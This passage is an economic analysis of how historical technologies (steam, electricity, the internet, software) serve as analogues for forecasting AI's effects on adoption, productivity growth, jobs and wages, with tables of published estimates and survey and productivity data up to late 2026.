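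Bekar and his co-authors save the concept of a general-purpose technology, but their defence makes it much less useful for forecasting. They define these technologies by technical features, such as a wide range of uses and a lack of substitutes, and say that an economic effect is possible but not required. They count lasers as an example, although lasers fitted easily into existing industries and caused no visible change in national growth. Only the early mathematical models predicted that productivity must slow down and then surge, and Bekar and his co-authors say that economists designed those models to produce that result. The models also assumed that everyone recognises a general-purpose technology when it arrives. On this account, proving that a new technology is general-purpose does not establish when, or whether, it will raise growth.

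They also argue that researchers can prove that a technology is general-purpose but can hardly ever prove that it isn't, because supporting evidence might turn up later. This is reasonable for a historian classifying past inventions, but it means that almost no disappointing result would lead a forecaster to reject the claim that a technology is general-purpose.

### The candidates that failed

Baily and colleagues illustrate the category with 16 examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet. They adapted the list from a 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, but left out its last two entries, biotechnology and nanotechnology. They may have done this to save space, since they also left out the wheel and the aeroplane, but a reader who draws lessons from the shorter list will see only successes.

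Several other technologies once looked like strong candidates:

- **Nuclear power.** In the 1950s officials expected it to provide electricity "too cheap to meter," and engineers worked on nuclear ships, aircraft and excavation. Its costs rose instead, and it now supplies about 9% of the world's electricity.
- **Nanotechnology.** In 2001 officials at the US National Science Foundation forecast a market of $1 trillion by 2015. Some counts reached that figure by including the full price of any product with a tiny engineered component, but nobody has found an effect on national productivity.
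- **Biotechnology.** It has produced important medicines and crops. Bekar and colleagues call it an emerging general-purpose technology, but its economic effects remain concentrated in a few industries.
- **Hydrogen fuel cells.** They had many of the right features, according to Bekar and colleagues, but engineers couldn't make them efficient enough for wide use.

Some of these may still succeed, as electricity did after a slow start, but omitting them makes a forecast too optimistic. The peak contributions in Crafts's table are 0.26 points for steam, 0.98 for electricity and 1.86 for computers, which average about 1.0. If there were six serious candidates and the other three added roughly nothing, the average is about 0.5. Nobody knows the number of candidates, because historians have written far more about the inventions that worked.

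The omission also makes delays look more encouraging than they are. Suppose that half of all candidates eventually succeed, and that 40% of the successes show a clear economic effect within 20 years. For a candidate that has shown nothing after 20 years, the chance of eventual success is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1} = 37.5\%$$

These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change in confidence doesn't depend on them, as long as some successful technologies show results within 20 years. Each year without a result should lower confidence a little, even though electricity took decades. David was right that slow productivity growth in 1990 didn't prove computers had failed, but it was still weak evidence against them. The history of electricity couldn't show this because everyone already knew that electricity had eventually raised productivity.

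## What do steam, electricity, the internet and software each imply for AI?

Paul David had one obvious analogue for the computer, but people forecasting the effects of AI have at least four. The choice matters because steam took about a century to have its largest effect on British growth, while the computer boom began about 25 years after the first microprocessor. An analogue may also be good for one outcome, such as the speed of adoption, but poor for another, such as wages.

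### Steam

Steam engines took over work that people and animals had done, as AI does, and they led to other inventions, such as the railway. Like AI's data centres, they used a lot of energy. But a mill owner who wanted steam power had to buy an engine, find room for it and bring in coal. With AI, the supplier builds the plant and customers reach it through computers they already own, so steam is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

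Steam is also a poor guide to the delay before productivity gains, because engines made up a tiny part of the economy for so long. A technology that makes its own industry 10% more productive every year adds 0.01 percentage points to annual growth if that industry is 0.1% of the economy, but 0.4 points if it is 4%. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) points out that steam engines reached 4% of output only in the 1860s, about 100 years after their introduction. Software is already at about 4% in some economies. This is a good reason to expect AI to affect growth sooner than steam did, provided it improves most software production.

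Steam's history is more useful for thinking about wages. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in nineteenth-century Manchester working 18-hour days for collapsing pay after machines took over weaving. In the early Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and wages kept pace with output only after about 1850. Britain's population roughly doubled in the 50 years before that, which probably held wages down too. Still, this pattern doesn't depend on coal or iron, so AI could also make a country richer for decades before most of its workers benefit.

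### Electricity

AI suppliers, like power companies, run large central plants and charge customers for what they use. The better-known resemblance is that users of both have to reorganise before they gain much. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* compares a company that adds a chatbot to its customer-support page with a factory owner who installs a dynamo and changes nothing else.

Reorganising an office mostly takes staff time, though, so a company has less reason than a factory owner did to wait for old equipment to wear out, and AI can do some of the redesign. But unlike an electric motor, AI makes mistakes, so the company also has to decide who will check its work. The history of electricity is a good reason to expect some delay, but we can't use it to predict how long the delay will be.

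Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used electricity to forecast the date and size of AI's effect. They say productivity gains from electricity arrived about 30 years after its invention. Because machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, they expected AI's gains within a few years. But counting 30 years from 2012, when a deep-learning system won a major image-recognition contest, puts the gains in 2042, and counting from ChatGPT's release puts them in 2052.

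To estimate how much AI would raise growth, Aghion and Bunel compared labour productivity growth in Europe before and during its electricity boom. Growth was 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, so they assumed that AI would add the difference, 1.3 points a year, for a decade from 2024. This attributes the whole increase to electricity. They left out 1914–1920 to avoid the effects of war and reconstruction, but Europe was still recovering well into the 1920s. The five-country factory study described earlier also found no general boost from electric power.

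The history of later technologies is more encouraging for workers than that of steam. Kishtainy writes that new technologies created more new kinds of work in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries than before, including jobs for engineers and telephone operators, and that this raised wages.

### The internet

People use AI through phones, browsers and office programs they already have, much as the internet first reached many homes over existing telephone lines. The internet is therefore a good guide to how quickly people get access to AI, but a weaker one to what they do with it. The internet moves information between people who still do the work themselves, while AI does part of the work. Serving each extra user also costs more with AI, because every answer uses computing power, while a website can serve one more reader for almost nothing.

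The internet's effect on productivity is hard to separate from that of computers. DeLong puts the internet's total contribution in its first decade at about 1% of output, but gives no calculation. Crafts estimates that computers and communications equipment together contributed 1.86 percentage points a year in the late 1990s. Someone who compares AI to the internet could therefore defend a very wide range of forecasts.

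DeLong also explains how an information technology can spread quickly and save little time. Suppose a worker spends a share $w$ of the day writing and the rest reading. AI lets everyone write three times as fast, and as a result three times as much text arrives to be read. The worker saves time overall only if

$$\frac{w}{3} + 3(1-w) < 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w > \frac{3}{4}$$

If colleagues respond by writing three times as much and nobody uses AI to read faster, anyone who spends less than three quarters of the day writing ends up worse off. These assumptions are extreme, but people whose inboxes filled up after email arrived faced a similar problem.

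If AI affects jobs as the internet did, it will cause losses in particular occupations. Travellers now book flights on airline websites instead of phoning a travel agent, but the internet did not put most people out of work.

### Software

Software is the closest of the four comparisons because AI is itself software. A supplier can copy a program to millions of customers overnight, but large firms spend years fitting it to their records and routines. Aghion and Bunel also based a forecast on the computer boom. By their figures, American labour productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1996 to 2007, so AI would add 0.8 points a year if it had the same effect. Growth then fell to 1.0%, below its rate before the boom, and they expect AI's boost to be temporary too.

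AI differs from older software mainly in how it is made. Bontadini and colleagues explain that programmers used to write the rules, whereas in machine learning the computer finds them from examples. AI can therefore do things that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as recognising a face, which suggests a larger effect than older software had. It can also write software, which could shorten the years firms spend fitting software to their work. But its errors are harder to predict than those of ordinary programs, which could make firms slower to rely on it.

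Software's history also provides the best data on jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) divides American employers by when they first hired anyone. From 1978 to 1998, firms that were already operating before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs. Newer firms added 43.1 million and had 42% of all payroll jobs by 1998. But old firms close and new ones replace them in any 20-year period, so much of this shift would have happened without computers.

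The comparison between industries is a better test. By 1982, older firms had lost more jobs in industries more exposed to automation, by about 5% of an industry's 1978 employment for each standard deviation of exposure. By 1998, the estimated loss at older firms was 9% and the estimated gain at newer firms was 6%, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that jobs disappeared early is therefore stronger than the evidence that new ones replaced them.

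Researchers also disagree about whether computers created new kinds of work. By one count, job titles added in the previous decade accounted for 3.8% of American work in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000, which suggests a late surge in new kinds of work. By another count, the share fell from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same decade.

The speed of change may matter more for jobs than which past technology AI is compared with. In Esposito and Zhang's model of AI, a sudden improvement cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25% and then recover.

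### Forecasts that add up tasks

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth estimate how much work AI can do and how much money that saves, rather than copying a past boom. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) set out the usual method, which multiplies four numbers to get the rise in total factor productivity over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research.

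| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, middle | Aghion and Bunel, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |

Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate is almost ten times Acemoglu's, though both use the same formula. The first row accounts for about a factor of three of that difference. Acemoglu's source rated tasks. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study that instead rated the abilities jobs require, and they had to assume that the share of output was similar to the share of tasks.

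The second row accounts for another factor of two. Acemoglu's 23% is an estimate of the share of computer-vision tasks worth automating at current prices, and using it for the whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year. Their assumption is better because steady falls in cost are among the easier things to forecast. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, calculate that the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by about 24% a year from 2007 to 2024.

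The savings in the third row come from experiments with the AI of 2023 and earlier, which could not do the software tasks lasting several hours that the best models were completing by late 2025. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu's figure is therefore better read as an estimate of the effect of early chatbots than as a forecast for AI.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applied the method industry by industry for slow, medium and fast adoption (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) quotes the OECD's latest summary, in which AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly. The gain is up to 1.3 points if firms adopt AI as quickly as people took up mobile phones and it also becomes more capable. Labour productivity in the seven large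 economies the OECD studied grew by only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023.

The task method still relies on historical comparison, because the forecaster has to choose a past technology whose adoption AI will match. The OECD's fastest scenario changes both adoption and capability, so the gap between 0.2 and 1.3 doesn't show the effect of adoption speed alone.

Most other recent estimates fall between Acemoglu's and the OECD's highest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, against 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues also cite the Wharton Budget Model, which projects that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035. Oxford Economics' *AI macroeconomic impact modelling*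 projects that American productivity will be about 3.5% higher after ten years. The table converts these ten-year totals into yearly figures.

| Forecast | Method | Points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks | 0.07 |
| Wharton Budget Model | Economic model | about 0.15 |
| Oxford Economics | Economic model | about 0.35 |
| OECD | Tasks, by industry | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Tasks | 0.68 |
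| Aghion and Bunel | Computer boom | 0.8 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Electricity boom | 1.3 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Growth accounting for software and other knowledge | up to 1.0 in the US, about 0.3 in Europe |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some measure total factor productivity and others labour productivity, which also includes the effect of extra equipment. Bontadini and colleagues note that published estimates for labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

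Baily and colleagues tried instead to work out what kind of invention generative AI is. Their scheme includes the light bulb, which gave growth a short-lived boost, the dynamo, whose boost lasted longer, and the microscope, whose effect on growth can last because it makes research itself more productive. They found examples of AI helping with research, such as repairing imperfect images from telescopes and simulating experiments. In September 2025 they wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that generative AI was both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. By spring 2026 they called the evidence "suggestive." They had also warned that generative AI might be no more important than earlier information technology, in which case it would not lift growth above its existing trend.

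An OECD review, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology*, finds that generative AI appears to have the defining features of a general-purpose technology and that productivity gains may take time. But a technology can have those features without visibly affecting national growth, as happened with the laser.

### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for expecting AI to follow the pattern of electricity and computers. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit, so AI could improve very quickly and still take decades to transform the economy.

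AI products lag behind AI methods partly because learning from the real world is slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat every human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could move them to harder conditions only as safety allowed. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every industry.

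Adoption is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions such as criminal sentencing and child protection, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late to be useful.

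They also expect people to move to other work as AI makes some tasks cheap. On this view, AI will not take over a large part of the economy in any single year, because the set of valuable tasks will keep changing.

Some of the most direct replies are in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The paper argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask a chatbot about a patient today. Because AI can respond to ordinary requests, as a junior colleague would, it needs much less customization than earlier software. The paper also notes that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. It therefore attributes the decades that self-driving cars took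 to how inefficiently those systems learned, and argues that future AI may learn faster.

This reply is strong on adoption but weaker on economic effect. Doctors who consult a chatbot have adopted AI, but their hospital treats more patients only if it changes its appointments, staffing and legal responsibilities. Early electric mills also had motors long before they gained much from them. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that gains take decades is questionable for computers, which Crafts found were already adding 0.69 percentage points a year to growth between 1974 and 1990.

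The replies are strongest for AI companies, which face few regulations, know the technology well and could use new models in their own research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. That may be true of hospitals and courts, but it matters less if the improved AI can do the whole job of the people who run them.

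In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), the two sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They differed on how soon it will arrive. Three members of the AI 2027 team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected real-world obstacles to take much longer to overcome.

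### What if AI can replace labour in general?

Steam, electricity and computers each took over some tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all tasks, including research, people may have no others to move to, and none of the four comparisons would be a sound basis for forecasting growth or jobs.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides two million years of estimated world output into three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output in each period grew about a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a fourth period might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. But the pattern includes only two accelerations, fewer than the waves that long-wave theorists rely on, and the figures for early periods are largely guesswork.

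Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, relies more on a mechanism. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Today a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. If AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can buy more of both. Let each dollar of machines and AI produce $a$ dollars of output a year, let the economy invest a share $s$ of its output, and let a share $\delta$ of the machines wear out each year. Output then grows at the rate

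$$g = s\,a - \delta$$

Suppose $50,000 of equipment does work worth $100,000 a year, so annual output per dollar of equipment, $a$, is 2. If the economy invests a quarter of its output and a fifth of its machines wear out each year, it grows by 0.25 × 2 − 0.2, or 30% a year. These numbers are invented, and an economy whose equipment produced much less would grow far more slowly. AI researchers could also raise $a$ by improving technology, and then growth would speed up. Davidson argued that output and population had reinforced each other in this way for most of history, until richer families began having fewer children.

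In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for economic growth about ten times faster than today's. They weighed nine objections, including regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody could be highly confident of it.

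The most serious objection concerns bottlenecks. Suppose that every product needs the same mix of tasks as before, and AI does 80% of the work at no cost. The other 20% still takes as long as before, so output can rise at most fivefold. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises its result as showing that the sectors hardest to improve still hold growth back. Earlier automation followed this pattern. Machines now do most of the farming in rich countries, and people spend most of their money on other things.

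A bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but not how fast. If a fivefold rise takes 20 years, growth is about 8% a year, but if it takes six, growth is above 30% a year until output reaches the limit. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tasks would remain and how quickly AI could take them over.

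Physical work is the most obvious thing that could prevent runaway growth from AI. Kishtainy cites the economist William Nordhaus, who tested whether the conditions for such growth were in place and found that most were far from being met. Much of the economy consists of jobs like cutting hair and comforting small children. But Nordhaus's tests predate ChatGPT, and they measured economic trends that would change only after AI had begun to replace labour widely. They are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun, but not that it can't happen.

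Forecasters expect rapid AI progress to reduce labor force participation even if AI doesn't fully replace workers. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, economists in the Karger survey thought that 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, compared with 62.6% in 2025. They forecast 59.2% if progress is slow, so the difference between rapid and slow progress accounts for a little more than half of the decline they expect in the rapid scenario.

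### Which comparison suits which outcome?

Forecasters can use the internet as the analogue for access to AI and software as the analogue for its economic effect, because those are different stages. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with that of AI 2027 can produce an inconsistent one, but this combination is consistent. Averaging the four analogues would add little. Averaging improved forecasts of product sales when researchers had many older products to use, but here there are only four cases, two of them closely related and all of them successes. The table includes the case where AI replaces labour in general, which depends on what AI will be able to do and not on any earlier technology.

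| Comparison | Speed of adoption | Delay before productivity gains | Size of gains, points a year | Jobs and wages | Defensible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Many decades | 60 to 100 years | Up to about 0.3 | Some trades collapse, and wages lag for decades | The risk that wages lag behind output |
| Electricity | Decades | About 40 years in US factories | About 1.0 in the US at its peak | New kinds of work appear, and wages rise | The need to reorganise first, but not the length of the delay |
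| Internet | Years | Unclear | Hard to separate from computers | Particular occupations shrink | How fast people gain access |
| Software | Quick to buy, slow to use fully | About 25 years from the microprocessor, or much less by Crafts's figures | 0.7 to 1.9 | Older firms cut jobs first, and newer firms may add them later | Delay and size of gains, while people still do much of the work |
| AI as a general substitute for labour | As fast as companies can build and power it | Possibly short | Possibly 30 or more | Wages may stop rising with output | Growth and jobs, but only if AI can do nearly all work, including physical work |

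## Which comparisons has AI's record supported so far?

By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, there was enough evidence to test claims about how fast people adopt generative AI. Four years is a short time for testing claims about productivity, since the productivity boom from computers took much longer to arrive.

### Use by individuals

Americans took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, if adoption is timed from the first mass-market product. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed about 10,000 working-age adults in August and November 2024. They modelled their questions on the government's 1984 questions about computers to make the answers comparable. About 27% of workers used generative AI for their job two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 25% who used a computer at work three years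 after IBM released its PC. Nobody measured PC use any earlier, so the intervals differ by a year. The gap was wider when use outside work was included. Nearly 40% of adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the PC after three years and 20% for the internet after two, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

Use has risen since then, though more slowly. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports, from the same survey, that 54.6% of adults used generative AI in 2025, up 10 points in a year. The same economists' *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, at Harvard University, put the figure at 60.8% in August 2026.

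Use at work has been less steady. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40.7% of workers used AI at work in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. The August figure was 40.5%. Chance alone would not usually produce a drop of nearly five points in samples of this size, so either some workers stopped using AI or the two samples differed in some other way.

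The comparison depends heavily on the starting year. According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took. If that took AI three and a half years, PCs took about ten and a half. The table shows the comparison with each starting date moved and everything else kept the same.

| PC clock starts | AI clock starts | Years for PCs | Years for AI | AI's speed relative to PCs |
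|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC, 1981 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3 times |
| Apple II, 1977 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 15 | 3.5 | 4 times |
| IBM PC, 1981 | First sales of access to GPT-3, 2020 | 10.5 | 6 | 1.8 times |
| IBM PC, 1981 | Deep learning's image-recognition win, 2012 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0.8 times |

Daly dates AI even earlier, to the 1940s and 1950s. She compares the nearly 70 years from then to ChatGPT with the nearly 100 years between Michael Faraday's experiments and electricity's effect on productivity. By her dates, AI has been about as slow as electricity. Her dates suit questions about how long a technology takes to go from invention to economic effect, while the 2022 date suits questions about how fast people adopt a finished product. It is a mistake to date one technology from its invention and the other from its finished product.

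One way around the problem is to compare technologies at the same level of use. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) does this for 16 European countries, using a survey that has covered the internet since 2002 and generative AI since 2025. This method can show whether one technology spread more evenly than another, but not whether it spread faster. In 2025, 49% of people in the European Union with a high level of education used generative AI, compared with 22% of those with a low level.

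Among earlier technologies, the internet is still the best guide to how people gain access to AI, and the evidence for that is fairly strong. It spread somewhat more slowly than AI, though, because its users needed a modem and a subscription.

### Use and spending by firms

Firms have adopted AI much more slowly than their employees. The US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 10% had by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau started asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. An S-curve fitted to the whole series would therefore show a surge caused by the change in the question.

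Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Growth was faster under the old wording, with the share rising by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). But half a year of figures that vary by three percentage points can't establish a slowdown.

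These percentages give every firm equal weight, whatever its size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the share for November 2025 to January 2026 is 18% with equal weights and 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025, but Baily and colleagues point out that it used a convenience sample with many large corporations.

Workers use AI less intensively than any of these figures suggests. They spent 5.3% of their hours using generative AI in August 2026, by the Harvard tracker's estimate. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and on under 3% of job tasks. People doing nearly the same work differ a lot in whether they use AI, so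 something other than its ability to do the task is keeping many of them from using it.

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than the share of firms using AI. Quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Most of this twelvefold increase must have come from customers who spent more or switched from rivals. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, though 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year.

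Some of the new spending probably pays for agents, programs that do long tasks with little supervision. The survey of hours may undercount their use, because a programmer who leaves an agent running all day might report using AI for twenty minutes. Even so, $17 billion a quarter is about 0.2% of American output, and some of Anthropic's customers are abroad.

Software is the closest match to AI so far. The evidence for this comparison is moderately strong for firms in general but weaker for the heaviest users, whose spending has grown faster than the comparison would suggest.

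### Why fast adoption says little about the economic effect

Cheap access speeds up adoption but also makes it weaker evidence that a product is valuable. Someone who spent well over a thousand dollars on a computer in 1984 presumably expected to get at least that much value from it, while someone who opens a free chatbot needs to expect very little. Smartphones also spread quickly, reaching most American adults within about six years of the iPhone's launch in 2007, yet productivity growth stayed slow through the 2010s.

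Organisations also have to change how they work. Daly describes lenders that use AI to review loan application documents, which saves money but leaves the rest of the process as it was.

Adoption rates can't be used to date AI's effect on productivity either. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, some 18 years after commercial supply began, and factory productivity surged 20 years later. Generative AI reached about 5% of work hours in under four years. If 5% marks the same point in both histories, AI's surge would come in about 2046. If AI also passes through the later stages about five times as fast as electricity did, the surge would come in about 2030. The adoption figures are consistent with both dates, and hours of work and horsepower aren't really the same kind of quantity.

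Fast adoption removes one possible source of delay, because AI's effects do not have to wait decades for people to get access to it, as the effects of steam did.

### Productivity

American productivity growth has picked up. On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%. Because quarterly figures can change this much, growth over a year is a safer measure, and it was 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 growth has averaged 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

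The dispute is over the cause. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) splits the growth of output per hour in American business into its sources.

| | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, % a year | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Of which total factor productivity, points | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Most of the recent improvement came from investment and from firms working their people and equipment harder. Together these contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their earlier contribution. Gains from reorganising work should appear in total factor productivity, which has barely improved. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows it rising by 1.1% in the four quarters to mid-2026, but falling by 0.4% when adjusted for how hard firms were using their workers and machines.

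Heavy investment in AI could raise output whether or not AI is useful, because building data centres counts towards output. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes nearly all of the third quarter's growth in investment to AI and warns that the economy is vulnerable if the boom collapses. Total factor productivity is weak, as the productivity J-curve predicts at this stage, but it would also be weak if the investment were wasted.

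Evidence by industry is mixed too. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker rose 13.7% in the information industries in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. But output per worker has long grown faster in those industries, and both figures are about 1.8 times their own averages since 2010, so growth sped up by about the same proportion in the information industries as in the whole economy.

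These industries' acceleration matters more when measured in percentage points. They produce roughly 5.5% of American output and grew 6 points faster than usual, which would add about 0.3 points to the economy's growth, a third of its total acceleration. But they include the data centres that sell computing to AI users, so some of the gain comes from supplying AI and doesn't show whether customers benefit from it. Li compared 2024–2025 with 2006–2019 and found that professional services contributed more to growth in the later period, but information, finance and education did not, although all four industries are among the heaviest adopters of AI.

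Studies of firms have produced mixed results. According to a summary by the bank BMO, an Atlanta Fed survey of nearly 750 executives in March 2026 found generally positive gains, mostly from efficiency and innovation and less from extra equipment. Daly cites another 2026 survey, of more than 5,000 executives, that found little effect on productivity or employment over three years. The results may differ partly because the first survey covered a year in which AI improved quickly, while the second averaged over a longer period.

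Workers' estimates of the time they save suggest a rough upper limit on how much chatbots have raised productivity. Bick and colleagues calculated that the 1.4% of working hours people said they were saving in 2024 could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, the 2.1% reported in August 2026 would raise it by about 1.6%, or a little over 0.4 points a year since ChatGPT's release. Even if workers turned all the time they saved into output, that would be less than half of the one-point rise in labour productivity growth. Agents that work unattended could add to the gain.

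Recent productivity figures best match the computer boom of the 1990s, but the support is weak. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of fast growth. With data to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% judged by labour productivity and 21% judged by total factor productivity. When the model was rerun with data only up to 1997, labour productivity again gave the more optimistic signal. The present figures are therefore compatible with the start of a boom. The rerun can't show that such figures are more likely than not to be followed by a boom, because it covers only a case where a boom did follow.

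### Jobs and whole projects

The clearest sign that AI has affected jobs is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Findings from other countries are weaker. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*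 (November 2026).

The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI is making employers reluctant to hire young people. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom are obvious candidates. The American and French studies partly allow for this by comparing exposed and unexposed jobs, but only if the hiring slump would have affected both groups equally.

In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Since about 18% of firms were using AI, at most about a quarter of the users reported any change. A firm that stops recruiting graduates might not count this as a change in employment, so the survey doesn't contradict the findings of Brynjolfsson and his co-authors.

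This resembles the history of software and the internet, in which particular occupations shrank while total employment held up. Support for this comparison is moderate for the United States and weak elsewhere. Pay data also give some support to the comparison with steam. American workers' hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while productivity rose 2.4%. The share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. But that share was falling long before ChatGPT, and energy prices pushed up inflation in 2026.

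AI's ability to do whole jobs has changed much faster than employment. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and the next best models in its table scored about 21%.

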